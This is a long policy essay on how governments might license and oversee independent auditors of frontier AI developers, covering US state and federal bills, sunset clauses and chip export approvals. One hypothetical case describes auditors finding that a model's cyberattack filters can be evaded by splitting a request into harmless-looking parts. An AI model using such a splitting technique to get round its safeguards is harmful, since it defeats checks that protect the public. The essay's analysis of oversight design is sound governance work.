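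Virginia's SB 384 only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is feasible. If the commission favours one, it must also consider whether to license IVOs and which agency could do it. The law does not specify who would choose and pay the verifiers, what would count as a conflict of interest, or how verifiers could lose approval. The study received $25,000, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). A more ambitious House bill, described in VPAP's *HB797* (2026), would have required the state's information technology agency to issue licences.

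| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it require developers to have audits? | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The company assessed | The company assessed | The developer |
| Main conflict rules | No control by the client, no fee tied to the result | No tie likely to impair independence, no auditing of one's own work | No financial interest either way, no fee tied to the result |
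| Renewal of approval | No fixed term, annual report | Annual fee | No approval scheme |
| Removal of an auditor | Agency procedures due by 2028 | Agency decides after notice and a chance to respond | No approval scheme |

Bills elsewhere would combine the two approaches or copy parts of them. One in the Ohio Legislature would let the attorney general license independent verification organizations (IVOs) that prove they are independent of the AI industry. Another in the New York State Senate would have a state office accredit verifiers and set rules for revoking accreditation.

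### The federal bill

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, license IVOs, with an authorised budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee.

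In July the sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It moves the licensing power from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Smaller frontier developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and the auditor would not need a licence.

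The under secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding that an IVO had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from it, lost its independence, relied on obsolete methods or failed in its other duties. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to record the problems they find in writing.

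However, the licensing provisions set no expiry date, and an IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed. Injured people would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The women who sued TÜV Rheinland over PIP breast implants accused it of carelessness, which would not be enough under this bill.

The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If no suitable body applied for a license, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

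LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that put new auditing duties on AI developers, so it would probably displace the Illinois requirement.

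### Two auditors for every risk

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a more elaborate system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Private auditors could eventually check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government would decide whether that framework meets federal standards, because that decision affects what future standards should require.

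Checks on whether developers follow their frameworks would go through up to three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. A government team and an accredited IVO both examine the developer. The developer chooses the IVO.
3. Two IVOs examine the developer. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

The blueprint applies this separately to five risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI. In the third phase, a developer would therefore undergo ten private examinations in each cycle, though one IVO could handle several. Work on a risk would pass to IVOs only after an official certified, against fixed criteria, that enough accredited IVOs existed. Without that certification, the government would continue the work alone.

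Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the regulator would use it to pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs). The regulator would cap the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from one developer. Both IVOs and government teams would have to rotate, and people who move between examiners and the developers they examine would face restrictions. The government would also carry out some examinations itself in every phase and for every risk.

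Much of this resembles the new system tested in the Gujarat pollution trial, which combined central payment, assigned auditors and repeat checks. But ARI would assign only half of the private auditors. Although the fund would stop a developer from withholding a fee, an auditor chosen by the developer would still know that the developer decides whether to choose it again.

The revenue cap may be difficult to apply when few developers are large enough to be covered. With a cap of 20%, an IVO with no other income would need at least five of them as clients. If there were only five, each such IVO would have to work for all of them and would have no new developer to rotate to. ARI says the cap should depend on the size of the market, which probably means a high cap at first.

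### Anthropic's ratings and random assignment

Anthropic (2026) published a framework for governments in June. Under it, large developers would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models. It would then publish a review in which it stated whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk.

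Evaluators would have to certify their independence to qualify. They might have to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment ties. Anthropic also suggests a waiting period before evaluators take other jobs, and a shared industry fund to pay for their work.

To discourage developers from seeking the most lenient evaluator, government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria fixed in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Anthropic presents these measures as options, so a legislature could adopt most of the framework and still let developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic has an interest in developers keeping that choice, because it is one of the companies that would be evaluated.

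The framework does not set a term for an evaluator's licence or list grounds for ending it. Its penalties apply to the developer. If an agency found that an evaluator was biased or unqualified, or lacked enough time or access, the agency could seek to fine the developer or stop it from releasing more models until the developer corrected the problem. This would give developers a reason to avoid evaluators with poor reputations.

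Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes OpenAI's proposal as weaker than Anthropic's framework and the federal draft, because developers would hire their own auditors without a government licensing system.

### When one auditor passes a developer and the other fails it

Suppose that a developer's safety framework promises to block at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer is in the third phase of ARI's system and wants to release a new model. The auditor it chose measures 99.4% and passes it. The auditor that the government assigned finds that the filters block only 92% of attacks when the user splits a request into harmless-looking parts, and fails it. ARI's blueprint would lead to roughly the following steps:

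1. The regulator reviews the case, because the two results differ markedly. Neither auditor can overrule the other.
2. The developer halts the release. ARI wants every framework to contain conditions for stopping, and recommends a halt when people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate.
3. Government examiners repeat the tests. If they suspect a deeper problem, they can open a special examination of the developer's practices.
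4. The regulator decides. If the filters fall short of the promise, the developer must repair them and may face a penalty. If they don't, the release goes ahead.
5. The regulator considers whether either auditor acted in bad faith, which could cost it its accreditation.

The examiners might find that both auditors measured correctly, because the framework never specified whether split requests count. The regulator would then have to decide whether the framework is good enough, a question ARI reserves for the government.

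The auditor that passed the developer may not have thought of splitting requests. ARI links the loss of accreditation in these disputes to bad faith, so an honest but weak auditor could keep its accreditation. The regulator would presumably have to deal with such an auditor through its regular inspections of auditors' work.

ARI sets no deadline for settling the dispute. A halt of several weeks could cost the developer far more than the audit did. A fair regulator would therefore be under pressure to decide quickly, and a hostile one could do a lot of damage by delaying its decision.

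### If the licensing agency is captured

The government settles disagreements between auditors, so the benefit of having two depends on the regulator. Suppose a developer has a serious safety failure. The auditor it chose is lenient and reports such failures 30% of the time, while a stricter assigned auditor reports them 70% of the time. If their results are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one reports the failure (1 − 0.7 × 0.3) and a 21% chance that both do (0.3 × 0.7).

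| Arrangement | Failures that lead to action |
|---|---|
| Chosen auditor only | 30% |
| Both auditors, with disputes settled correctly | 79% |
| Both auditors, with a captured regulator that always accepts the pass | 21% |
| Captured regulator also assigns a second lenient auditor | 9% |

The first row assumes that even a captured regulator must act on a lone auditor's adverse report. With two auditors, the regulator can cite a pass from one to dismiss a fail from the other, so the developer does better than it would with one. The numbers are invented, and the 79% would be lower if the two auditors used similar methods, because they would tend to miss the same failures.

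ARI's regulator would accredit the auditors, assign half of them and settle their disputes, and nobody else could withdraw an accreditation. Government examinations would not help much, since the examiners would answer to the same authorities. Outside checks would come from protected whistleblowers, reviews by the Government Accountability Office, states that set stricter rules and an expiry date for the system. But the blueprint does not call for publishing individual examination reports, so the public might never learn that a developer had failed an audit by its assigned auditor.

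A captured agency would find it harder to hide such a disagreement under Anthropic's framework, because evaluators would publish their own reviews. Random assignment would also stop the agency from picking a friendly evaluator for a particular developer. But the agency could still give strict evaluators poor ratings and keep them out of the selection pool.

Anthropic's other limits mainly protect developers from a hostile agency. The agency could not punish a developer based on its own view of the risk, and it might have to ask a court to impose any remedy. These limits would not stop an agency that was too friendly to developers from doing nothing.

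The federal bill would put licensing under the commerce secretary, the official who ordered the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June. Expert panels would advise on licences. State attorneys general could request IVO reports, and IVOs could refer violations directly to them. The attorneys general could sue the developer, but they could not revoke or restore an IVO's licence.

In California, an auditor's employees can take evidence of misconduct to the attorney general or the labour commissioner as well as to the agency that runs the register. Illinois has no licensing agency to capture, but this lets developers choose their own auditors.

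### Government backstop or private competition

ARI argues that the government must always be able to do the examinations itself, because no healthy market of private verifiers exists and one may never emerge. Europe's shortage of device certifiers supports this concern. A government with its own examiners can also remove a failing IVO more easily, because its examiners can take over the work. American prosecutors had no such replacement for KPMG after Arthur Andersen collapsed. For the same reason, ARI opposes protecting IVOs from lawsuits once the government relies mainly on their examinations.

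ARI expects that government examiners could match private ones in skill but would struggle to keep up with the number of examinations. It may be optimistic about skill, because AI developers pay very well. The draft Great American AI Act would have let CAISI pay experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows.

Fathom argues that private verifiers would keep up with the science better than a law that prescribed one test, which could soon be out of date. Competing IVOs could keep refining their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice. This is a good argument against writing tests into statutes. But IVOs would also compete for developers' business, and a developer may prefer an easy pass to an accurate assessment, as banks did when they shopped for ratings on mortgage securities.

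Revoking an IVO's license after a failure is also a slow way to correct poor testing. Catastrophes are rare, so an IVO could approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster. Government examiners who repeat some of its work can discover poor testing within weeks.

ARI does not say what share of examinations the government should repeat, but even a modest share could include work by most IVOs. If government examiners repeated a random 20% of examinations, an IVO that conducted ten would have an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. At 5%, the chance would be 40%. On this evidence, the government should keep repeating examinations even if private firms can do most of the work and invent better tests.

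### If both fail

If private verifiers approved a dangerous model and government examiners missed it too, outside researchers could still compare the developer's published claims with the model's behaviour, and employees could report what they had seen. Both ARI and Anthropic want legal protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Injured people could also sue. Neither proposal would give a developer immunity for complying with the rules, and SB 813 leaves Californian courts free to disagree with an audit.

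Lawsuits mostly help after the damage, though, and can be slow, as the PIP cases were. A catastrophe could also cost more than a developer can pay. Anthropic's framework therefore also covers stockpiles, disease surveillance and stronger infrastructure, which would limit the harm from an attack that wasn't prevented. Anthropic warns that these take years to build.

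## Sunset clauses and emergency powers that lapse

California legislators dropped the three-year limit on auditors' approvals from SB 813, so a bad auditor will lose its approval only if somebody makes a case against it. Sunset clauses can also set time limits on a government's own powers. American surveillance law has had one since 2008, and several AI proposals now do too.

### Who has to win the vote

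Suppose Congress gives an agency permanent power to block AI models, and the president wants to keep it. To repeal it over his veto, critics need two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If the power instead expires after five years, renewing it requires a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so 41 senators can usually end it by blocking renewal.

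A sunset clause works only if the holder of the power cannot renew it alone. A US president's declaration of national emergency expires after a year, but the president can extend it by publishing a notice. Presidents have kept Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran in force this way for more than 45 years.

An expiry date can apply to a permission, an institution's mandate or an emergency order. If one auditor's licence expires, its clients can go to another auditor, but if the licensing agency's mandate expires, nobody can license auditors. A developer forced to take its model offline by an emergency order can put it back online when the order expires.

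Whoever would gain from a lapse can demand more for supporting renewal as the expiry date approaches. If a lapse would end inspections, developers can ask for weaker ones in return for their support. But if only the agency's mandate expires, and the law still forbids developers to release a model without the agency's approval, they cannot release anything and will want a quick renewal.

### Section 702 and its renewals

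Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies. A special court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, but does not approve individual targets. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They also collect Americans' messages with those targets, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

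Congress has set a new end date each time it has renewed Section 702, and has made most of its changes to the law then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

| Vote | New end date | What had come out beforehand | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 (creation) | End of 2012 | President Bush's secret wiretapping without warrants | Yearly court approval of the programme |
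| December 2012 | End of 2017 | A court had found some collection unconstitutional, but the details were secret | None |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Edward Snowden's leaks, and improper searches by the NSA | Court orders for a few FBI searches, limits on one kind of collection |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | FBI searches for protesters, journalists, political donors and members of Congress | Prior approval, written reasons and penalties for FBI searches |
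| April 2026 (two short extensions) | 12 June 2026 | The FBI had not tracked one of its search methods | None |

The 2012 renewal shows how secrecy can defeat a sunset review. The court had ruled in October 2011 that the NSA was unlawfully collecting some purely domestic messages, but the public could not read the ruling until August 2013, eight months after Congress voted.

The 2018 renewal required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told the Senate that the FBI never complied in the six years the rule was in force. Goitein works for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement.

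The next renewal was harder, and Congress needed a short extension from December 2023 to April 2024. A House amendment to require warrants failed in a 212–212 tie. The final law instead required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for information about an American, and to write down their reasons. The deputy director had to approve searches about politicians or journalists. Congress renewed the power for only two years, the shortest term until then, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

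The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, says the FBI followed the rules more than 99% of the time in 2024 and 2025. Goitein accepts that known violations have fallen, but points out that the FBI did not count or audit searches made with one of its methods. The 2024 law also can't explain the whole decline in searches, which had numbered nearly 3 million in 2021. Most of the decline followed changes the FBI made to its search systems and training before Congress voted. The approaching deadline may have encouraged those changes, though the FBI was also under pressure from the court.

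Supporters of a power can use its renewal to expand it. The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also required more types of companies to help with surveillance, added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects, and let officials search the data to vet foreigners travelling to the United States.

### The deadline of June 2026

Before the 2026 deadline, the House rejected both an 18-month extension without reforms and a five-year extension with some changes, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. The earlier reforms had satisfied some former critics. House Judiciary Committee Chairman Jim Jordan had voted for a warrant requirement in 2024, but Holland & Knight (2026) quotes him saying that the changes since then had made "a huge difference".

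In April, Congress extended Section 702 by ten days. When those ran out, it extended the power until 12 June, by 261 votes to 111 in the House (The Washington Times, 2026). The dispute then moved away from surveillance. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed any extension because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) instead blames Trump for linking the renewal to an unrelated voting bill. On 5 June, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House failed to pass one the following week, and Section 702 expired for the first time on 12 June, the same day Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5.

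Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the provision expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a court order issued before the expiry remains valid until its own end date, and the court had reportedly approved the programme in March for a year. Companies must still hand over messages and remain protected from lawsuits for doing so. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

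The lapse has therefore given Congress nine months to negotiate while the programme continues, and it has helped the critics. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hope to revive the power before then by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress would otherwise pass "a very different 702" next year. As of 18 November, it was undecided whether the defence bill would include the power.

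A government can also look for another legal basis for a power that lapses. Days before Section 702's expiry, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft an executive order to replace the authority if necessary. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, by the government's count, over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702, so few presidents would give it up because Congress missed a deadline.

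### A cybersecurity law that few people want to end

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. The White House and industry both want a long renewal (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). The law nevertheless expired on 1 October 2025 because its extension was part of a spending bill that Congress failed to pass.

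Congress restored it six weeks later, when the government shutdown ended, but only until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days during another budget dispute, and Congress then extended it to 30 September. A further stopgap moved the date to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The law is in force today, 5 December, but if Congress does nothing, it will lapse in six days, for the third time.

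Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the cyber information-sharing law, has refused a long renewal unless it includes a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). His condition has little to do with whether sharing attack data works. Business groups want Congress to bypass the dispute by putting a ten-year renewal in the defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

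This law has had four deadlines in 15 months, two of which were missed. None led to a serious review of the law's merits. The deadlines mainly gave people with other demands something to bargain with, while companies had to keep asking their lawyers whether it was still safe to share a warning.

### How often reviews end anything

American states have more experience with sunset reviews than Congress. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within a few years. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed them, about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies.

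Texas has one of the most active sunset review systems. Most state agencies there expire unless the legislature votes to keep them, usually every 12 years. Before the vote, a commission made up mostly of legislators examines each agency and recommends changes. Since 1977 Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or transferred about 50 more, out of several hundred reviews. Far more often, it keeps the agency and changes its rules or management.

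Reviews of occupational licences have ended even less. In 2015 the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in 40 years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. In one of them, Alabama later started licensing barbers again. Licensed barbers have a strong reason to attend review hearings, while customers stay at home because they might save only a little on a haircut. AI auditors with valuable licences would probably attend hearings about them for the same reason as the barbers.

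Reviews may still be useful. Most of the agencies may have deserved to survive, and an agency that expects a review may correct its faults beforehand. Researchers also cannot easily tell which changes a legislature would have made without a deadline. But the record gives little reason to expect a sunset clause to remove a gatekeeper that has organised supporters.

Texas has also come close to ending agencies by accident. In 2019 legislators could not agree on who should license plumbers, and missed the deadline for renewing the plumbing board. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board operating with emergency powers still in force from Hurricane Harvey two years earlier.

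### What would expire under the AI proposals

ARI's blueprint, the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan, and Anthropic's framework use expiry dates in different ways:

| Proposal | What expires | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | The whole system of standards, examinations and disclosure | After nine years | Federal duties and powers end |
| ARI | An emergency order | After 72 hours | The developer may resume |
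| Anthropic (optional) | A provisional restriction | After a set period without court approval | The restriction is reversed |
| Great American AI Act | The override of state laws on AI development | After three years | States may regulate again |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI's authorities | After three years | The centre loses its powers, including licensing auditors |

ARI would spread reviews of the system's parts over its later years and have the Government Accountability Office examine each before the end date. Congress would then have evidence to consider, which it lacked when it renewed Section 702 in 2012.

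The two end dates in the Great American AI Act, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, would make a deal more likely. If both provisions lapsed, developers who want one national rule would lose it, and people who want federal testing would lose CAISI. If only CAISI's powers expired, developers could wait for its testing to end, and states would still be unable to replace it. The sponsors have since moved auditor licensing into a separate bill and given it no end date.

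### The June suspension under a 72-hour rule

ARI would let only senior officials named in the law issue emergency orders. An order could stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model. It could also require a particular repair or recall a model already in use. Each order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent, and either side could appeal.

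Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Under ARI's rule, the government would have had until 5:21 p.m. on Monday to go to court.

| Government's decision | Court's decision | Time under restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not go to court | None | 3 days |
| Goes to court on Monday | Refuses after one week | 10 days |
| Goes to court on Monday | Refuses after two weeks | 17 days |
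| Goes to court on Monday | Upholds the order | As long as the court allows |

The order stays in force while the court considers the request. ARI would end it after a fixed period without a ruling, but does not say how long that period should be. The actual restrictions lasted 18 days, so the rule might have shortened them by two weeks or by almost nothing. A seven-day limit would have guaranteed Anthropic either a ruling or the return of its models by 22 June.

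The larger difference is that by Monday officials would have had to give a judge Amazon's findings in writing, perhaps in a closed hearing, and explain what severe harm was imminent. Instead, they gave Anthropic their evidence only verbally, and in their letter they named no specific flaw. Anthropic could have replied that its older models found the same software flaws. It might not have finished the tests to show this over a weekend, but it could have presented the results while the court was deciding.

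The government might still have won. Judges often defer to officials on national security, as two of three did when they upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in September. But even if the government had won, customers would have known which danger the court accepted and what Anthropic had to fix. Anthropic would also have been in a stronger position to negotiate than it was when it made its four promises to the government, after more than two weeks with its best models restricted and no date for their return.

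Officials could avoid the limits of an emergency procedure for AI by using another law. Commerce used export controls, and the procedure would not limit those unless Congress made it the only way to suspend a model on safety grounds. Congress would also have to forbid officials from issuing a second 72-hour order on the same evidence.

Anthropic offers legislators a stricter option, under which an agency could restrict a model only by suing the developer. Fable 5 would have stayed online until a judge ruled. Legislators could add an exception for imminent catastrophes, allowing a provisional restriction that ends unless a court upholds it within a set period. Another of Anthropic's options would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an official risk assessment that found a significant danger of catastrophe. A report from Amazon, which was not Fable's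 designated evaluator, would probably not have qualified. This limit would have prevented a mistaken suspension in June, but it could delay the response to a real danger that an outsider discovered first.

### Is nine years too long?

A law written nine years ago, in December 2017, would predate OpenAI's first GPT model and fit today's AI very badly. Under a nine-year term, a regulator that fails at a random time keeps its powers for an average of 4.5 years before Congress has to vote, compared with 1.5 years under a three-year term. If Congress has only a 50% chance of noticing the failure at each vote, the regulator keeps its powers after failing for an average of 13.5 years under the nine-year term and 4.5 years under the three-year term.

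But more deadlines create more chances for the law to lapse by accident. If each deadline carries a 10% risk that an unrelated dispute causes a lapse, the chance of at least one accidental lapse over nine years is 10% with one deadline and 27% with three. The cybersecurity law's record of accidental lapses is much worse than that.

Legislators could keep ARI's nine-year term for the basic law and give the powers under it much shorter terms. Auditors might have to requalify every three years, and the official who decides which models count as dangerous might have to publish new reasons every year. Examinations would continue if one auditor's accreditation lapsed. ARI already wants the regulator to update its safety standards on a regular cycle, which addresses much of the concern about outdated rules but does little about a captured regulator, because the same regulator would write the updates.

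Congress could also guarantee a separate vote on renewal several months before the end date, so that nobody could attach renewal to a budget or a voting bill. Later Congresses can change such a rule, but they would have to do it openly.

### When a lapse removes protection

A federal programme for securing dangerous chemicals against terrorists expired in July 2023, after Senator Paul blocked a quick renewal. Federal inspectors could no longer make high-risk plants follow security plans or check their workers against the terrorist watch list. Two years later, Congress still had not renewed the programme. A federal AI law could lapse the same way, perhaps just as a developer was preparing its most dangerous model.

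One remedy, taken from the rules for ending Section 702, is to let existing AI orders and examinations run to their own end dates, so an accidental lapse would not stop all supervision overnight. ARI would also leave states free to pass stricter laws, so the yearly audits in Illinois could continue without a federal regulator. People in states that had relied entirely on federal rules would have less protection.

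ARI's blueprint would end the duty to report safety incidents, the federal protection for whistleblowers and the government's emergency powers on the same day. Officials can abuse the power to shut down a model, so there is good reason to make them justify it every few years. It is harder to see why a developer's duty to report a dangerous accident should end when Congress fails to agree on a renewal. If Congress made the reporting and whistleblower rules permanent, a developer that wanted weaker supervision would have less to gain from blocking the renewal.

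## Chip export licences: withdrawing trust from factories and data centres

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off its foreign users within hours of losing permission to serve them. Nobody can cut off an AI chip in a foreign company's building in the same way, because the chip keeps working after the seller's export licence ends. The US government therefore has to decide which foreign buyers to trust before the chips are shipped. Its validated end-user programme approves named sites in advance. In 2025 the government withdrew this approval from several foreign-owned chip factories in China without accusing any of them of misconduct.

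### What an export licence controls

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It widened the controls a year later, and in December 2024 it extended them to more chipmaking equipment, including some that foreign companies make abroad. The rules apply abroad because nearly all advanced chips depend on American designs, software or machines.

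Officials have the most power before the goods leave the country. Afterwards they can inspect a site, prosecute a company or refuse to license its next order. Refusing licences works better against factories than against data centres, because a chipmaking machine needs spare parts and visits from its maker's engineers for as long as it runs, while an AI chip can work for years with little support.

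In May 2026 the bureau told exporters that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips. Quartz (2026) reported that some subsidiaries may have bought chips without licences during the previous year, after the Trump administration stopped enforcing broader Biden-era rules. The bureau replied that the requirement dated from 2023. It did not order data centres to switch anything off. Its guidance said that "bona fide operators" who otherwise follow the rules could keep using their chips until further notice, but the bureau did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026).

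### Validated end users

The bureau created the validated end-user programme in 2007. Once it approves a site, suppliers can ship the listed goods there without a separate licence for each delivery. The original version covers sites in China and India.

Applicants describe their ownership, their links to governments and armed forces, the goods they want and where they will use them. Someone authorised to bind the company must agree in writing to visits by American officials, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. The conditions in the Federal Register (2024) limit goods in China to civilian uses. A company may use the goods only at approved sites that it owns or controls, and needs permission to pass them on. It must promptly report any important change to the information it gave.

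Inspections resemble the checks American officials make on ordinary foreign buyers, as the bureau explains in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The inspections depend on the host country's cooperation. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office found that Commerce had no agreement with China on visits to approved sites, and recommended suspending the programme there until it had one. The two governments agreed on a procedure in 2009.

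A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, and sometimes other agencies, decides who qualifies. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* gives its voting rules, a form of threshold approval. Admitting a site requires a unanimous vote and removing it only a majority, which with four members means four votes and three. A department that disagrees can take the case to a higher committee, but the procedure doesn't give the company that right. The vote can stop one department's mistake, but it offers little protection against a change of White House policy, because all the departments answer to the president.

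The programme's rules allow the government to revise, suspend or revoke any approval, and they list no grounds for removal, so a company can lose its approval without breaking a condition. Because the rules set no expiry date, a company can also keep its approval indefinitely if nobody acts.

### The withdrawals of 2025

The South Korean memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China. When the 2022 controls threatened their supply of American machines, the bureau gave them a temporary waiver. In 2023 it replaced the waiver with open-ended approval under the programme, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025).

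On 29 August 2025 the bureau announced that it would end these approvals. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), it called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. The programme began under President George W. Bush, though the Biden administration expanded it for the Korean companies.

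The bureau's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three entries: Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiaries, and a factory in Dalian still listed under Intel's name, although Intel had finished selling it to SK Hynix that March. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost the approval for its Nanjing factory on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

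The companies had 120 days, until 31 December, to obtain licences. The public had no chance to comment, because export-control law exempts such decisions from the usual consultation. The bureau expected 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra work at 495 hours, or about half an hour each. This estimate excludes the time companies spend waiting for an answer.

| Date | Treatment of the Korean companies' Chinese factories |
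|---|---|
| October 2022 | New controls, with a temporary waiver |
| October 2023 | Open-ended approval |
| August 2025 | Bureau announces the end of that approval |
| From January 2026 | Annual licences |
| November 2026 | Officials hold up machines for expanding the Dalian factory |

The notice period let the factories keep running, much as website owners could keep their Entrust certificates for a while. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix then received annual licences. An annual licence works like requalification, except that the government can change the standard each year as it wishes.

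In August 2025 the bureau had said it would license the operation of existing factories but did not intend to license expansions or technology upgrades. In practice the distinction has been less clear. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), relaying an October report from the news agency, describes both companies upgrading their Chinese factories to make more advanced memory chips. Samsung said it was doing so in close cooperation with Washington. A company that fears losing next year's licence has good reason to buy equipment this year. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, found that both were increasing their spending on equipment there through 2027, even as their future access to Western machines became less predictable.

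SK Hynix had less success in Dalian. It wanted machines to increase production there and argued that the income would help pay for new factories in New York, but US officials held up the approval, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). On 4 December Reuters reported that the company's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had dropped its option on the New York site. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presents this as proof that American controls defeat themselves. Global Times has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Solidigm says only that it is considering sites worldwide. But the New York governor's office also blamed the federal government for failing to remove the obstacles.

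### Had the factories changed?

The public evidence points to a change in policy rather than in the factories. The bureau cited no diverted machine, failed inspection or false report. Dalian had a new owner, SK Hynix, but that company already held approval for its other site. The bureau's stated reason, fairness to American competitors, would have applied equally in 2023.

A government may still have good reasons to stop trusting a site whose owner has behaved well. China could seize a foreign factory or pressure its staff to share what they know, and either would do more damage if the factory had more advanced machines. Officials may also have had secret evidence, but they gave a commercial explanation when they could have cited a security concern without giving details, as governments often do.

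This weakens one of the programme's main attractions. Companies accept inspections and restrictions because approval spares them years of applications. If a compliant site can lose its approval when the government changes, companies have less reason to spend money getting approved.

### Approving overseas data centres

In October 2024 the Biden administration opened a second version of the programme to data centres abroad, except in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. It expected about ten applications a year. The Federal Register notice asks for much more than the factory version does:

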